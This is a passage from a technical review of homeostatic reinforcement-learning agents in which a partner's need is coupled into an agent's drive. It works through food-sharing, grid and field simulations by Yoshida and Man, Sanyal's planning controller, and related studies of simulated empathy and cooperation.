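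Hunger makes food more rewarding to real animals, but severe thirst reduces their interest in it. The drive formula produces both effects when $n > m > 1$. With $n=3$ and $m=2$, a meal of 0.1 reduces the drive of an agent with an energy deficit of 0.5 by about 0.10. If the agent also has a water deficit of 0.5, the same meal reduces its drive by only 0.065.

Another option is to state how likely each internal state ought to be, and to define drive as the negative logarithm of that probability. Yoshida and Man do this in the food-sharing environment, where they give high energy a preferred probability of 0.95 and low energy 0.05. The drives are then about 0.05 and 3.00, and a meal that lifts the agent from low to high reduces its drive by 2.94. (The small drive that remains at high energy has no effect on learning, because it cancels out when one drive is subtracted from another.)

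These two approaches are closely related. If the preferred probabilities follow a bell curve centred on the set point, their negative logarithm is a squared error plus a constant. Keramati and Gutkin interpret the probabilities as describing the internal states to which evolution has confined a species. In a simulation, the programmer chooses the probabilities.

### Damage and slow needs

In the examples so far, hunger only raises an agent's drive. Hunger also makes a vulnerable agent less able to recover. In Yoshida and Man's two-dimensional environment, an agent loses the ability to move when its energy falls below −0.7. The drive is about 0.49 on either side of that threshold, so crossing it brings almost no immediate penalty. But energy falls by 0.001 per step, and an immobile agent that nobody feeds will die 300 steps later.

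A learner therefore discovers the importance of damage only through the poor rewards that follow. With $\gamma=0.99$, a drive 300 steps ahead has about 5% of the weight of the next one, and a drive 1,000 steps ahead has about 0.004%. An agent can thus neglect a need that builds up slowly, such as wear in a joint, even if it will eventually be fatal. Raising $\gamma$ towards 1 gives such needs more weight, but the agent then has to work out which of thousands of earlier actions caused them.

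*Need is All You Need* makes a neural network's ability to learn vulnerable. The network classifies images of handwritten digits, and the digits can raise or lower its learning rate. Classifying them correctly helps the network regulate its own functioning, so a mistake can affect how well it learns afterwards.

### What single agents have learned

Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could only move its internal state up or down by one unit at a time. It started 30 units from the set point and didn't know which states were good. Over a million steps, it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 such agents running for 1,500 steps each, the largest deviation was 61 units. Keramati and Gutkin see this as a way for animals to learn to avoid lethal states without ever visiting them. But the result depends on how far the lethal states are from the set point. If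 a deviation of 50 units had been fatal, at least one of the 100,000 agents would have died while learning.

In *Reinforcement learning and neural architecture for behavioural homeostasis*, Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi (2023) noted that earlier work had been limited to small problems, and set out to scale it up with deep neural networks. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes one outcome, a 2024 simulation in which agents learned to move their whole bodies as a by-product of regulating their internal states, because they had to move to get food.

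The design is clearest in a related study of diet. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) built a simulated four-legged animal with eight motorised joints and put it in a walled field with ten red and ten blue food balls. Each colour supplied a different nutrient. Eating a ball raised the animal's level of that nutrient by 0.1. In the basic version, both levels fell by 0.00015 every twentieth of a second, so an animal that started at the set point and never ate would die in about five and a half minutes of simulated time.

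The reward was 100 times the fall in the squared-error drive, minus small penalties for tilting the body and using the motors. It included no term for walking or approaching food. After up to 150 million steps of training, or about 87 days of simulated time, the animals could walk to the food and choose the colour they needed.

Yoshida and colleagues then gave every ball the same mixture of nutrients, whatever its colour, so an animal could correct one deficit only by eating too much or too little of the other nutrient. The animals mostly settled on a compromise close to the ideal diet, as biologists have also seen in locusts. But when the mixture contained mostly the red nutrient, they ate too much of it. The researchers suspect that the animals were still going to blue balls to correct a blue deficit, as they had learned in training. The averages include only animals that survived the full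 test, so they are better evidence of how successful animals ate than of how reliably the method keeps an animal alive.

In another experiment, the researchers gave the blue nutrient up to sixteen times the weight of the red one in the drive. As blue's weight rose, the animals allowed larger errors in red, until they behaved almost as if red did not matter. A designer can therefore tune how much error an agent will accept in one need to meet another, and a coupling weight has to control the same trade-off.

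Giving some bodily variables higher priority than others can do more harm when one control signal affects several variables. *Gradual proactive regulation of body state by reinforcement learning of homeostasis*, an October 2025 preprint, models a body in which organs share nervous or hormonal signals. When priorities were uneven, a disturbance in one variable spread to the rest, and the whole system failed to return to its set point.

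According to Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, Dulberg and colleagues (2023) gave each of an agent's needs its own learner and let the learners compete over the next action. This modular agent coped more efficiently with complex environments than a single learner did. In *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025), agents with several declining needs began to plan ahead when resources were sparse, for example by stocking up.

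### Where the set points come from

Somebody chose the set points that all these agents defend. The mathematics shows that an agent will try to stay near its set point, whether or not the set point is a good one. Evolution adjusted animals' set points over a long time, but even animals do not always act to maintain them. When Keramati and Gutkin submitted their 2014 paper to the journal eLife, a reviewer objected that people often act against homeostasis, for example by overeating or taking drugs.

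To account for overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus for very tasty food, which the agent receives whether or not it is hungry. With a squared-error drive, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point. In the earlier example, a bonus of two points per meal would make an agent behave as if its set point were 0.1 instead of 0. Any reward or penalty from outside the drive can move an agent away from its set point, including the penalties for posture and motor use in the four-legged animal, though those were small.

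Keramati and Gutkin also limit the theory to rewards that have a corresponding regulatory system in the body, which they note some rewards, such as social ones, may lack. An agent that follows their original formula has no internal variable that another agent's hunger can disturb.

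## How a partner's need enters the agent's own regulation

A designer can add a partner's need to different parts of a homeostatic agent. Yoshida and Man add it to the agent's observations, to the drive that determines the reward, or to both. Sanyal adds it to the internal variables that the agent uses to plan.

### As an observation

In Yoshida and Man's observation-only design, the reward depends only on the Possessor's own drive. Training strengthens whatever use of the inputs brings more reward, so the Possessor's neural network learns to use the Partner's energy level only if doing so helps the Possessor regulate itself. In the food-sharing case, this information never helps, because eating is the selfish Possessor's best choice whether the Partner is full or starving.

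Observation could lead an agent to help its partner if the two needed each other. In the two-dimensional environment, either agent may have an accident that leaves it immobile until the other brings food, so even a selfish agent has some reason to keep its partner alive. This reason is weak because the chance of an accident is only 0.0005 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted chances over the agent's whole future add up to about 5%. Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents did not learn to help there either.

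In Sanyal's controller, the result of the observation-only condition was certain in advance, because the Partner's state cannot affect the score that selects actions when the coupling weight is zero. Sanyal acknowledges this and does not extend the result to richer systems.

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) ran a less predetermined test in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*. Their agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting in any single round but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each agent predicted its partner's next move from the history of play and used the prediction to choose its own. When the partner's payoff had no weight in that choice, the agents used their predictions only to increase their own payoffs, and pairs almost never cooperated, even after the researchers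 added a module that learned about the partner during play.

### As part of the drive

Yoshida and Man's coupled Possessor has the drive

$$D = D_{\text{self}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}},$$

with $w = 0.5$. Since reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next, it splits into two parts:

$$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_{\text{self},t} - D_{\text{self},t+1}) + w\,\beta\,(D_{\text{partner},t} - D_{\text{partner},t+1}).$$

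The first part is the ordinary homeostatic reward. The second is $w$ times the reward the Partner would receive if it were a homeostatic learner too.

Yoshida and Man's formula couples the agents' drives, although they describe the Possessor's energy state as coupled to the Partner's. The Possessor's energy does not fall when the Partner goes hungry, and the network receives no signal of the Partner's hunger unless the designer adds one to its observations. The learning algorithm uses the reward to adjust the policy during training. Therefore, after training, a Possessor with affective empathy alone passes food with no information about whether the Partner needs it at that moment.

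The two parts of the Possessor's drive add independently. A meal that lifts the Partner from low to high energy reduces the Possessor's drive by half of 2.94, or 1.47, whether the Possessor is full or starving. The Possessor's own hunger matters only because it could have eaten the meal instead.

In Yoshida and Man's grid environment, energy varies continuously and drive is the square of the energy deficit. A Possessor with a deficit of 0.2 earns three points by eating a meal of 0.1. Passing the meal to a Partner with a deficit of 0.5 lowers the Partner's drive by nine points, and at $w = 0.5$ the Possessor earns half of that, or 4.5, so it does better by passing. Leaving aside the effort of carrying the food, a Possessor with a deficit of $x$ gains more at this weight by passing when the Partner's deficit exceeds $2x - 0.05$, so the Partner usually has to be almost twice as hungry.

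### When the Possessor passes food

Yoshida and Man's published parameters for the food-sharing case let us calculate the coupling weight at which passing food becomes the better choice. An agent's drive is about 0.05 at high energy and 3.00 at low energy, and a high-energy agent that gets no food has a 0.1 chance of dropping to low energy. The calculation compares the expected drive after one step.

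Suppose the Possessor has high energy, the Partner has low energy, and $w$ is 0.5. If the Possessor eats, their energy levels stay the same, for a combined drive of $0.05 + 0.5 \times 3.00 = 1.55$. If it passes, the Partner's energy becomes high, and the Possessor's own expected drive is $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 3.00 = 0.35$. The combined drive is about 0.37, so passing is much better.

If both are at low energy, eating again gives 1.55, but passing leaves the Possessor hungry and gives 3.02. The Possessor therefore feeds itself first. The same arithmetic covers all four combinations:

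| Possessor | Partner | Possessor's expected loss from passing | Weighted gain for the Partner | Passing is better when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.29 | 2.94*w* | *w* > 0.1 |
| High | High | 0.29 | 0.29*w* | *w* > 1 |
| Low | Low | 2.94 | 2.94*w* | *w* > 1 |
| Low | High | 2.94 | 0.29*w* | *w* > 10 |

In each row, passing is the better choice when $w$ times the Partner's gain exceeds the Possessor's loss. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule for the evolution of altruism. The thresholds depend only on the chance of going hungry. The preferred probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 don't affect them, because the gap of 2.94 appears on both sides and cancels out.

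These results assume that an agent that receives food always ends the step at high energy. Yoshida and Man do not state the order of events, but they argue that eating is always best for the Possessor alone because passing the food exposes it to a drop in energy, which implies that eating does not. If an agent could eat and go hungry again within the same step, a Possessor at high energy would face the same risk whether it ate or passed. It would then gain nothing by eating, so any positive $w$ would make it feed a hungry Partner. The threshold when both are hungry would still be 1.

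Looking only one step ahead also understates the benefit of passing food. A meal keeps the Partner at high energy for ten steps on average, while the Possessor can recover its own loss by eating at the next step. With Yoshida and Man's discount factor of 0.99, and excluding runs that end in starvation, the minimum weight needed for the Possessor to feed a hungry Partner falls from 0.1 to about 0.01, far below the 0.5 they use.

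Coupling can work even when the Possessor doesn't observe the Partner. A Possessor that follows the rule "pass at high energy, eat at low energy" needs information only about itself, and its combined drive at $w = 0.5$ averages about 0.36 over a long run. A Possessor that also observes the Partner can wait to pass food until the Partner is hungry, which lowers the average to about 0.24. If the Possessor never passes food, the drive soon settles at 1.55. In this environment, most of the benefit comes from coupling, and observation mainly prevents wasted meals.

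### When the Partner's death ends the run

If the Partner spends ten steps in a row at low energy, the run ends for both agents, but the homeostatic reward still gives an uncoupled Possessor no reason to pass food. As the previous section showed, ending a run counts the same as keeping the final drive forever. A Possessor that has eaten at every step finishes with a drive of 0.05, the lowest possible, so when its Partner starves, it receives the same total reward as if it had gone on eating forever.

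A coupled Possessor in the same position finishes with a drive of 1.55, and the starved Partner counts as permanently hungry. The Possessor could have averaged 0.24 by sharing, so it loses a lot when the Partner dies.

The Partner's need can weigh enough to change which agent the Possessor feeds first. Suppose both are at low energy, but the Partner is one step from starving and the Possessor has only just become hungry. A Possessor that looks only one step ahead should eat, but one that plans further should pass the food to the Partner, because one step at 3.02, followed by a meal for itself, is much better than 1.55 forever. To plan this way, the Possessor must know or estimate how long the Partner has been hungry.

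All this assumes that the algorithm counts no reward after the run ends. If it carried expected rewards over into the next run, a selfish Possessor could lose reward, because Yoshida and Man set both energy levels at random when a run begins.

The final state is a familiar problem in reward shaping. The added rewards are usually differences in a quantity called a *potential*, and they normally cancel out over time. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that the last state's potential is left over when an episode ends, and that this can change which policy is best. The standard remedy, according to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to set the potential to zero in every terminal state.

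Applying this remedy to a coupled agent would make matters worse. The potential here is the negative of the drive, and a drive of zero means that neither agent needs anything. If the program set the final drive to zero, the Partner's death would eliminate the Possessor's drive and produce a reward of about 1.5 at $w = 0.5$. A simulation that continued after the Partner's death but deleted the Partner's term from the drive would also reward the death. A penalty equal to the drive at every step has the same fault.

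Sanyal avoids the problem by letting the actor's episode continue after the Partner dies. The Partner's energy is then zero, which continues to count as the largest possible shortfall in Sanyal's equations.

### As a disturbance before planning

Sanyal's controller, which does not learn, simulates the results of possible actions, scores the internal states it predicts for itself, and selects the action sequence with the best score. The Partner's need enters when those states are updated, before they are scored.

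Each agent has a true energy level between 0 and 1. This falls by a fixed amount at every step, falls further when the agent moves or touches a hazard, and rises with food. The actor also keeps an estimate of its own energy, $E_t$, and another of its Partner's, $\hat{E}_t$. With a set point of $s$, the *coupled distress* is

$$d_t = \max(0,\, s - E_t) + w\,\max(0,\, s - \hat{E}_t).$$

Only shortfalls count, so neither agent causes distress by being overfed. (Sanyal writes the weight as $\lambda$, but it has the same role as $w$.) The controller then predicts its energy, compares the prediction with the true value at the next step, and corrects its estimate:

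$$E^{\text{pred}}_t = E_t - k_h\,d_t,$$

$$E_{t+1} = E_t + k_{pe}\,\big(E^{\text{true}}_{t+1} - E^{\text{pred}}_t\big).$$

The constants $k_h$ and $k_{pe}$ set the strength of the two adjustments, and the program keeps all the energy values between 0 and 1.

A hungry Partner raises $d_t$, which lowers the predicted energy and so makes the prediction error larger. One might expect the actor to register itself as more depleted as a result, but the equations have the opposite effect. Substituting the first into the second gives

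$$E_{t+1} = E_t + k_{pe}\,(E^{\text{true}}_{t+1} - E_t) + k_{pe}k_h\,d_t,$$

and the last term is never negative. As printed, the equations push the actor's estimate of its own energy *up* when the Partner is hungry. The pressure to help has to come from the other variables that depend on $d_t$.

There are four variables in the score, which is the sum over the planned steps of

$$2.0\,V - 1.2\,A - 0.8\,N - 0.4\,B.$$

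The variables $V$, $A$, $N$ and $B$ come from an earlier single-agent controller, which Sanyal (2026) described in *ReCoN-Ipsundrum*. *Valence*, $V$, measures closeness to the set point. *Arousal*, $A$, reflects the size of prediction errors and of the demands on the agent. *Salience*, $N$, is a sensory signal that a feedback loop can sustain after its cause has gone. The *body-budget error*, $B$, was originally the distance between the agent's own resources and their set point. In the social version, $B$ is the coupled distress, $d_t$.

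### Whether the coupling is a welfare bonus

A simpler way to make an agent help is to add a bonus for the Partner's welfare to the score:

$$J_{\text{self}} + b\,U_{\text{partner}},$$

where $J_{\text{self}}$ is the agent's own score, $U_{\text{partner}}$ measures how well the Partner is doing, and $b$ is a weight. Sanyal states that the controller uses no such term and that the coupling is "not just a relabeled social reward bonus". The Partner's state only disturbs the actor's homeostatic variables, and the planner then scores those variables as usual.

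The body-budget term makes this hard to accept as it stands. Since $B$ is the coupled distress, its contribution to the score is

$$-0.4\,\max(0,\, s - E_t) \;-\; 0.4\,w\,\max(0,\, s - \hat{E}_t).$$

The second part works as a welfare bonus. It falls as the Partner's shortfall grows, and it has the same form as $b\,U_{\text{partner}}$, with $b = 0.4w$. The planner maximises it even though the program has no separate line for it.

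This is only a small part of the total effect, however. Sanyal reports how much each term favours passing over eating in a one-step task, where the Possessor starts with an energy of 0.55 and the Partner with 0.20:

| Term | Uncoupled | *w* = 0.95 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | −0.500 | −0.100 | +0.400 |
| Arousal | +0.150 | +0.208 | +0.058 |
| Salience | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Body budget | −0.050 | −0.031 | +0.019 |
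| Total | −0.400 | +0.077 | +0.477 |

Valence accounts for 84% of the change and the body budget for 4%. Valence also depends on coupled distress, so the Partner's welfare still affects the score, but less directly.

That path seems to make some difference. The effect of an ordinary bonus would grow linearly with its weight. A straight line between the two totals in the table crosses zero at a weight of about 0.80, but Sanyal's exact solver finds that the choice switches from eating to passing at about 0.91. Some step between the Partner's distress and the score must therefore make the effect nonlinear in the weight, so a bonus of fixed form would not reproduce the controller's behaviour at every weight.

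Sanyal's other argument rests on *lesions*, in which the experimenter disables part of a working controller. Cutting the coupling channel stops the helping and leaves the planner intact, which is good evidence that the helping depends on the channel. It does not distinguish coupling from a welfare bonus, though, because setting $b$ to zero in an agent with such a bonus could produce the same result.

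A better test would disable something the agent uses both to look after itself and to help, such as valence. A coupled agent should then become worse at both, whereas an agent with a separate bonus should still value its Partner's welfare. Sanyal's one-step task would be poorly suited to this test because, without the valence term, even the uncoupled agent prefers passing to eating by 0.100, although the Partner has no influence on its score. That preference comes from arousal, perhaps because a meal causes a large prediction error in the agent that eats it.

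Yoshida and Man's version leaves much less to dispute. The coupled reward is exactly the agent's own reward plus $w$ times the Partner's, and they call the coupling a term "in the individual's reward function" in their 2024 paper. The learner receives the same reward whether its designer adds the two drives before calculating the reward or adds the two rewards afterwards.

The choice of route still matters to an engineer. A term in the reward shapes the policy during training, so removing it later does not immediately change what the trained agent does. Sanyal's planner uses the coupling every time it selects an action, so cutting the channel changes its behaviour at once. The planner also needs continuing information about the Partner, which a policy trained with a coupled reward can do without.

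### Converting the weights

Some researchers divide a fixed amount of concern between the two agents. Albarracin and colleagues combine the agent's own expected costs, $G_{\text{self}}$, with the partner's, $G_{\text{other}}$:

$$(1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{self}} + \lambda\,G_{\text{other}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the partner's share of the total weight. If the agent's own weight is 1 and the partner's is $w$, then

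$$\lambda = \frac{w}{1+w}, \qquad w = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}.$$

The conversion preserves which action is best, but it changes the scale of the costs by a factor of $1+w$. This matters if the agent selects actions partly at random, because larger differences in cost make its choices more consistent. Albarracin and colleagues confirmed in simulation that rescaling both weights has the same effect as changing this consistency.

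The letter $\lambda$ is easy to misread, since Sanyal uses it for the additive weight:

| Setting | Value as published | *w* | Partner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshida and Man's coupled agents | *w* = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Sanyal's switch from eating to passing | *λ* = 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Albarracin and colleagues' empathic agents in the prediction test | *λ* = 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.60 |

Even after conversion, the same $w$ need not produce the same amount of help, because each study measures need differently: as a log-probability for Yoshida and Man's food-sharing agents, an energy shortfall for Sanyal's, and a game payoff for Albarracin's. The starting conditions matter too. Sanyal's threshold of 0.91 is much higher than the 0.1 calculated for Yoshida and Man's Possessor partly because Sanyal's Possessor, at an energy of 0.55, is still below its set point and has a good deal to gain from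 eating. A closer comparison is the case where both agents are hungry, for which the threshold is 1.

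## What the helping simulations found

In three environments of increasing difficulty, Yoshida and Man found that agents reliably learned to feed a partner only when the partner's drive was part of their own. They presented these experiments at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024 and published a longer version at ALIFE 2025, an artificial-life conference. In April 2026, Sanyal found the same difference between coupled and uncoupled agents using a controller that plans its actions instead of learning them.

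### Training and measurement

Yoshida and Man trained every agent with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent tries actions, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that turn out better than the network predicted. It also limits how far each update can move the policy, so a few lucky runs can't undo what the agent has learned. The network's memory carries information from one step to the next, which would let an agent track how long ago it last passed food.

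Each of the four conditions (none, cognitive, affective and full) had 20 training runs, and the coupled agents always had a weight of 0.5. The environments differed mainly in how much work it took to help:

| | Food sharing | Grid | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | None | Possessor moves among five cells | Both agents move freely in two dimensions |
| Energy | High or low | Falls by 0.003 per step | Falls by 0.001 per step |
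| A run ends when | Either agent spends ten steps in a row at low energy | Either agent's energy leaves the range −1 to 1 | Either agent's energy falls below −1 |
| Steps of training | 25,000 | 1 million | 20 million |

The main measure was how long a run lasted with both agents alive. This is a good test of helping in the first two environments, where the Partner cannot feed itself and survives for long only if the Possessor feeds it. It is a weaker test in the field, where both agents can find their own food.

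### Food sharing

A Partner that starts at high energy becomes hungry after ten steps on average and then lasts ten more, while one that starts hungry lasts only ten. If the Possessor never passes food, a run should therefore last about 15 steps on average, out of the 2,000 the experiment allowed.

Without coupling, the Possessor rarely passed food, and its runs did not get longer with training. Showing it the Partner's energy level made little difference. Both coupled versions learned to keep the pair alive for long periods, including the affective Possessor, which could not observe whether its Partner was hungry. This Possessor passed food very often, and Yoshida and Man suggest it had learned to oversupply the Partner.

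To test whether observation improved the timing, Yoshida and Man counted how often each Possessor passed food while the Partner was at low energy. The full-empathy Possessor did so most often. The affective Possessor did so about as often as the uncoupled ones, which they attribute to its Partner rarely being hungry.

This count is easy to misread, because it depends on how often the Partner goes hungry as well as on how the Possessor responds. The published transition probabilities show how large the effect could be. Suppose the affective Possessor passes whenever its own energy is high, and the full-empathy Possessor passes only when its own energy is high and the Partner's is low. Over 1,000 steps, one would expect roughly the following:

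| | Affective | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Food passed | 909 times | 91 times |
| Food passed to a hungry Partner | 9 times | 91 times |
| Steps with the Partner hungry | 9 | 91 |
| Steps with the Possessor hungry | 91 | 9 |

Under both policies, a hungry Partner gets food at the next step. The full-empathy Possessor scores ten times higher on the count because it lets its Partner go hungry ten times as often. It almost never feeds a full Partner, and it uses the steps it saves to feed itself.

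With these policies, being able to observe the Partner benefits the Possessor but leaves the Partner worse off, because the weight of 0.5 makes the Partner's hunger count half as much as the Possessor's own. The trained agents may not have followed these policies exactly, but the pattern matches the published description.

### Carrying food along a grid

In the grid, food is at the right-hand end and the Partner is stuck at the left. To help, the Possessor has to pick up food, walk four cells, pass it to the Partner and walk back, which takes ten steps. Feeding itself takes two steps once it is beside the food. Each agent uses one meal's worth of energy about every 33 steps, so a competent Possessor has plenty of time to feed both.

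The uncoupled Possessors still did not learn to help, whether or not they observed the Partner. In a later version of this task, where the Possessor had to infer the Partner's state, runs with cognitive empathy alone averaged between 295 and 368 steps. That is about as long as a Partner would last if it started at its set point and never ate (333 steps).

Coupled Possessors delivered food to their Partners, but those with affective coupling did so "indiscriminately", as Yoshida and Man put it. Their Partners' energy levels when fed varied widely, as did the Partners' drive. Energy is continuous here, so overfeeding is harmful. Feeding a Partner whose energy is above its set point raises both agents' drive, and the run ends if the Partner's energy exceeds 1.

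Memory could help an affective Possessor deliver one meal every 33 steps, but this steady rate only keeps the Partner's energy near its starting level. If the Partner started well below its set point, the Possessor would need some sign of the shortfall to make it up.

### Rescue in the field

In the field, both agents can collect, eat and pass food, and neither is fixed as Possessor or Partner. One network controls both agents and learns from their pooled experience. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move, and an accident can put either agent in this condition at any time.

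While both agents can move, the pair has an accident about once every 1,000 steps, and the injured agent then has about 300 steps to live. Two agents that fed themselves perfectly but never helped each other would therefore last about 1,300 steps on average. Yoshida and Man found that runs stayed short in both uncoupled conditions and that the agents did not learn to help.

One sequence from the affective condition illustrates helping. A blue agent has stopped moving because its energy is too low. A red agent collects a food pellet and brings it to the blue agent, which can then move again. The sequence shows that a coupled agent can rescue another, but the papers do not report how many injured agents received help in time.

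The two versions of the study also give different energy values for a meal, which affects how hard a rescue is. In the 2024 paper, a meal restores 0.3 units of energy, so one meal gets an injured agent moving again at any point before it dies. In the 2025 paper, a meal restores 0.1 units, so one meal is enough only during the first 100 of the 300 steps. After that, the rescuer must make a second trip and perhaps a third.

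It is also unclear how much the affective agents could observe. The published list of inputs includes a flag for whether an agent can move but doesn't specify which agent. If the flag describes the partner, even agents without cognitive empathy could tell when a rescue was needed.

The uncoupled agents' failure is more informative in the field than in the other environments because even a selfish agent has a weak reason to keep its partner alive there, as the previous section explained. The reason is weak partly because the discount factor was 0.99. At 0.999, an agent's discounted chances of a future accident would add up to about 50% instead of 5%. An agent that planned that far ahead might learn to rescue its partner as insurance, even without coupling, but Yoshida and Man did not try other discount factors.

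### Sanyal's replication

Sanyal tested the same four conditions in a one-step task and a longer one. In the one-step task, the actor's best choice switches from eating to passing at a coupling weight of about 0.91. When the uncoupled actor eats, it finishes at 0.79 and its partner at 0.19. When a coupled actor passes, it finishes at 0.54 and its partner at 0.44. Passing therefore moves a quarter of a unit from the actor to its partner and leaves the total unchanged.

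The longer task is a corridor with food at the left end, the partner at the right end and a hazard between them. The actor starts in the middle and has 18 steps. The uncoupled actor fetches the food, eats it and then does nothing while its partner declines. The coupled actor fetches the food and carries it the length of the corridor, handing it over at step nine:

| | Uncoupled | Coupled |
|---|---|---|
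| Share of runs with help | 0 | 1 |
| Actor's final energy | 0.745 | 0.605 |
| Partner's final energy | 0.02 | 0.27 |

Sanyal counts the partner as rescued in every coupled run, but "rescue" means only that a transfer raised the partner's energy above its starting level. The planner looks ten steps ahead, which is just far enough to include the delivery when the agent sets out. A horizon of only a few steps would have been too short.

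These figures have no error bars because both tasks are deterministic. Sanyal ran each condition with 64 random seeds and got identical results every time, which confirms that no hidden randomness affected the outcome. Because the 64 runs repeat one result, they don't show how the controller would behave in slightly different corridors.

Sanyal then interfered with the coupled controller in three ways. The first was a sham lesion, which leaves the coupling intact. Helping continued, so the lesion procedure itself does not disrupt the controller. The second was the lesion described in the previous section, which switches off the coupling but leaves the planner intact. Helping stopped in both tasks, and in the corridor the partner's final energy fell back to 0.02, so helping depends on the coupling channel.

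The third lesion kept the channel open but sent an incorrect value for the partner's energy. Helping stopped again, so it depends on the content of the signal and not just on an extra number in the equations. But the incorrect value could have stopped the help by making the partner appear well fed, so this test does not show that the actor can track a need that changes over time.

Two other design choices rule out alternative explanations for the helping. The actor's run continues after its partner dies, so the actor cannot be helping to prolong its run. Sanyal also turned off the original controller's bonuses for novelty and scenery, either of which might have drawn the actor down the corridor.

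The replication does not reproduce the difference between indiscriminate and well-timed feeding. In Sanyal's controller, the coupling channel passes the partner's current energy level to the planner, so the affective actor has the same information as the full-empathy actor and behaves identically.

### Whether the result is trivial

Anyone familiar with reinforcement learning could have predicted much of this. A coupled agent receives its own reward plus *w* times its partner's, so training should teach it to feed the partner whenever *w* times the partner's gain exceeds its own loss. On this view, the experiments show little more than that the learning algorithm works. Sanyal acknowledges this risk, writing that prosociality in synthetic systems is "easy to trivialize", partly because the reward may already include the other agent's welfare.

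The objection is correct for the food-sharing task. The thresholds in the previous section imply, before any training, that an uncoupled Possessor will always eat and that one with a coupling weight of 0.5 will share.

Sanyal replies that the partner's need disturbs the actor's regulation and is not a separate bonus in its objective. This is only partly true, as discussed in the previous section. Even if it were entirely true, it would not answer the objection, because the designer still chose to make the partner's need affect the score.

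Yoshida and Man's better reply is that their main finding is negative. Agents that could observe a partner's need, and could easily have met it, did not help. This matters to anyone who hopes a robot will become considerate once it can recognise distress. But the finding is only as general as the environments tested, and in the field a larger discount factor might have changed the result. The agent described earlier, which gave up some of its own freedom for its pet, also shows that a different kind of motivation can produce help without a coupled drive.

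Albarracin and colleagues expect the same split in any design that separates predicting a partner from valuing its outcomes. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs that only predicted each other never both cooperated, while pairs with a coupling weight of 1.5 did so in 95% of rounds. Because these agents have no energy to maintain and no set points, the result suggests that the split is robust but that homeostasis has little to do with it.

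The objection does go too far if it implies that any amount of coupling will produce help. When Albarracin and colleagues gave both players the same weight, mutual cooperation rose gradually:

| Coupling weight, *w* | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|
| 0.43 | 20% |
| 0.67 | 53% |
| 1.00 | 83% |
| 2.33 | 99% |

Sanyal's actor, too, would eat the food in the one-step task at Yoshida and Man's weight of 0.5, even though its score already includes its partner's distress.

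A reward for helping also doesn't guarantee that a learner will discover how to help. In the grid, the direct route to a first delivery takes six correct actions in a row, which an agent choosing at random among its five actions would produce about once in 15,600 attempts. The true odds are better because less direct routes also work. The agent must also learn to carry food past the point where it could have eaten it. An ordinary algorithm managed this within a million steps, which is a modest but real finding about learning that does not follow from the objection.

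### Missing comparisons

The coupled agents had needs of their own, but neither Yoshida and Man nor Sanyal tested an agent that had only its partner's drive, so their results don't show that an agent's own needs contributed to the helping. The results therefore can't support the 2023 essay's claim that a machine must itself be vulnerable before it will reliably avoid harming others.

Yoshida and Man's definition of vulnerability requires that an agent in poor condition also be less able to recover. Only the field environment meets this requirement. In the other two, a hungry Possessor can act as well as a full one until the run ends. Coupling still produced help in those two environments, which is a reason to doubt that helping depends on vulnerability.

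Run length would also be an unfair measure for an agent with only its partner's drive. In the food-sharing task, such a Possessor would pass food at every step. Its Partner would never go hungry again, but the Possessor would starve, ending the run after about 15 steps. A completely selfish Possessor would produce an equally short run, so the measure couldn't distinguish the two. A fair test would record the Partner's hunger directly, or use a helper that doesn't need to eat.

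Albarracin and colleagues simulated agents that gave positive weight to their partner's payoffs and negative weight to their own, and these pairs cooperated in every round. The best cooperation rate without negative weights was 98.3%. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents with limited energy almost never donated to each other in a competitive setting. They donated much more often in a cooperative one, where some gave away so much that they shut down. An agent's own needs may therefore matter less for making it help than for keeping it from giving away too much.

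A helper's body might still be useful for understanding a partner, since the self-decoder learns from the helper's own states. These experiments could not show this benefit because the program supplied the partner's true energy level.

Yoshida and Man also used only one coupling weight. By the earlier calculation, a Possessor that plans ahead should feed a hungry Partner at a weight of about 0.01, but nobody has checked whether a learner would detect such a small reward amid the random variation of training. The food-sharing experiments also omitted weights above 1, at which an agent gives its partner's needs more weight than its own.

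Finally, the partner is passive in every task except the field, the only one where it can look for food, refuse it or change its behaviour in response to help. There, an agent whose partner reliably brings food might learn to stop foraging for itself. Run length would not reveal this, because two agents can survive for a long time while one of them finds all the food.

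## Reading a partner's need from outward signals

The simulations described so far used the partner's exact energy level, but an animal or robot can observe only outward signs, such as a posture, a cry or a facial expression. Even an agent with only affective empathy must therefore estimate its partner's drive before adding it to its own. Yoshida and Man suggested in 2024 that agents might infer each other's states from emotional behaviour, and in 2025 they built agents that do this.

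### The self-decoder

In the new version, each agent has an *encoder*, a small neural network that turns its energy level into five numbers. These numbers are the agent's expression, which the other agent can observe. The encoder's weights are random, fixed, and identical in both agents, so a given energy level always produces the same five numbers, whichever agent has it. None of the numbers stands for a smile or a frown. Yoshida and Man justify giving both agents the same encoder by assuming that animals of one species express emotion through similar mechanisms.

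The Possessor has no access to the encoder's weights, but at every step it has both its own energy level, $s$, and its own expression, $v$. It uses these pairs to train the self-decoder, a second network that works in the opposite direction, from expression to energy. Training adjusts the self-decoder's parameters, $\theta$, to reduce the average squared error over $N$ examples:

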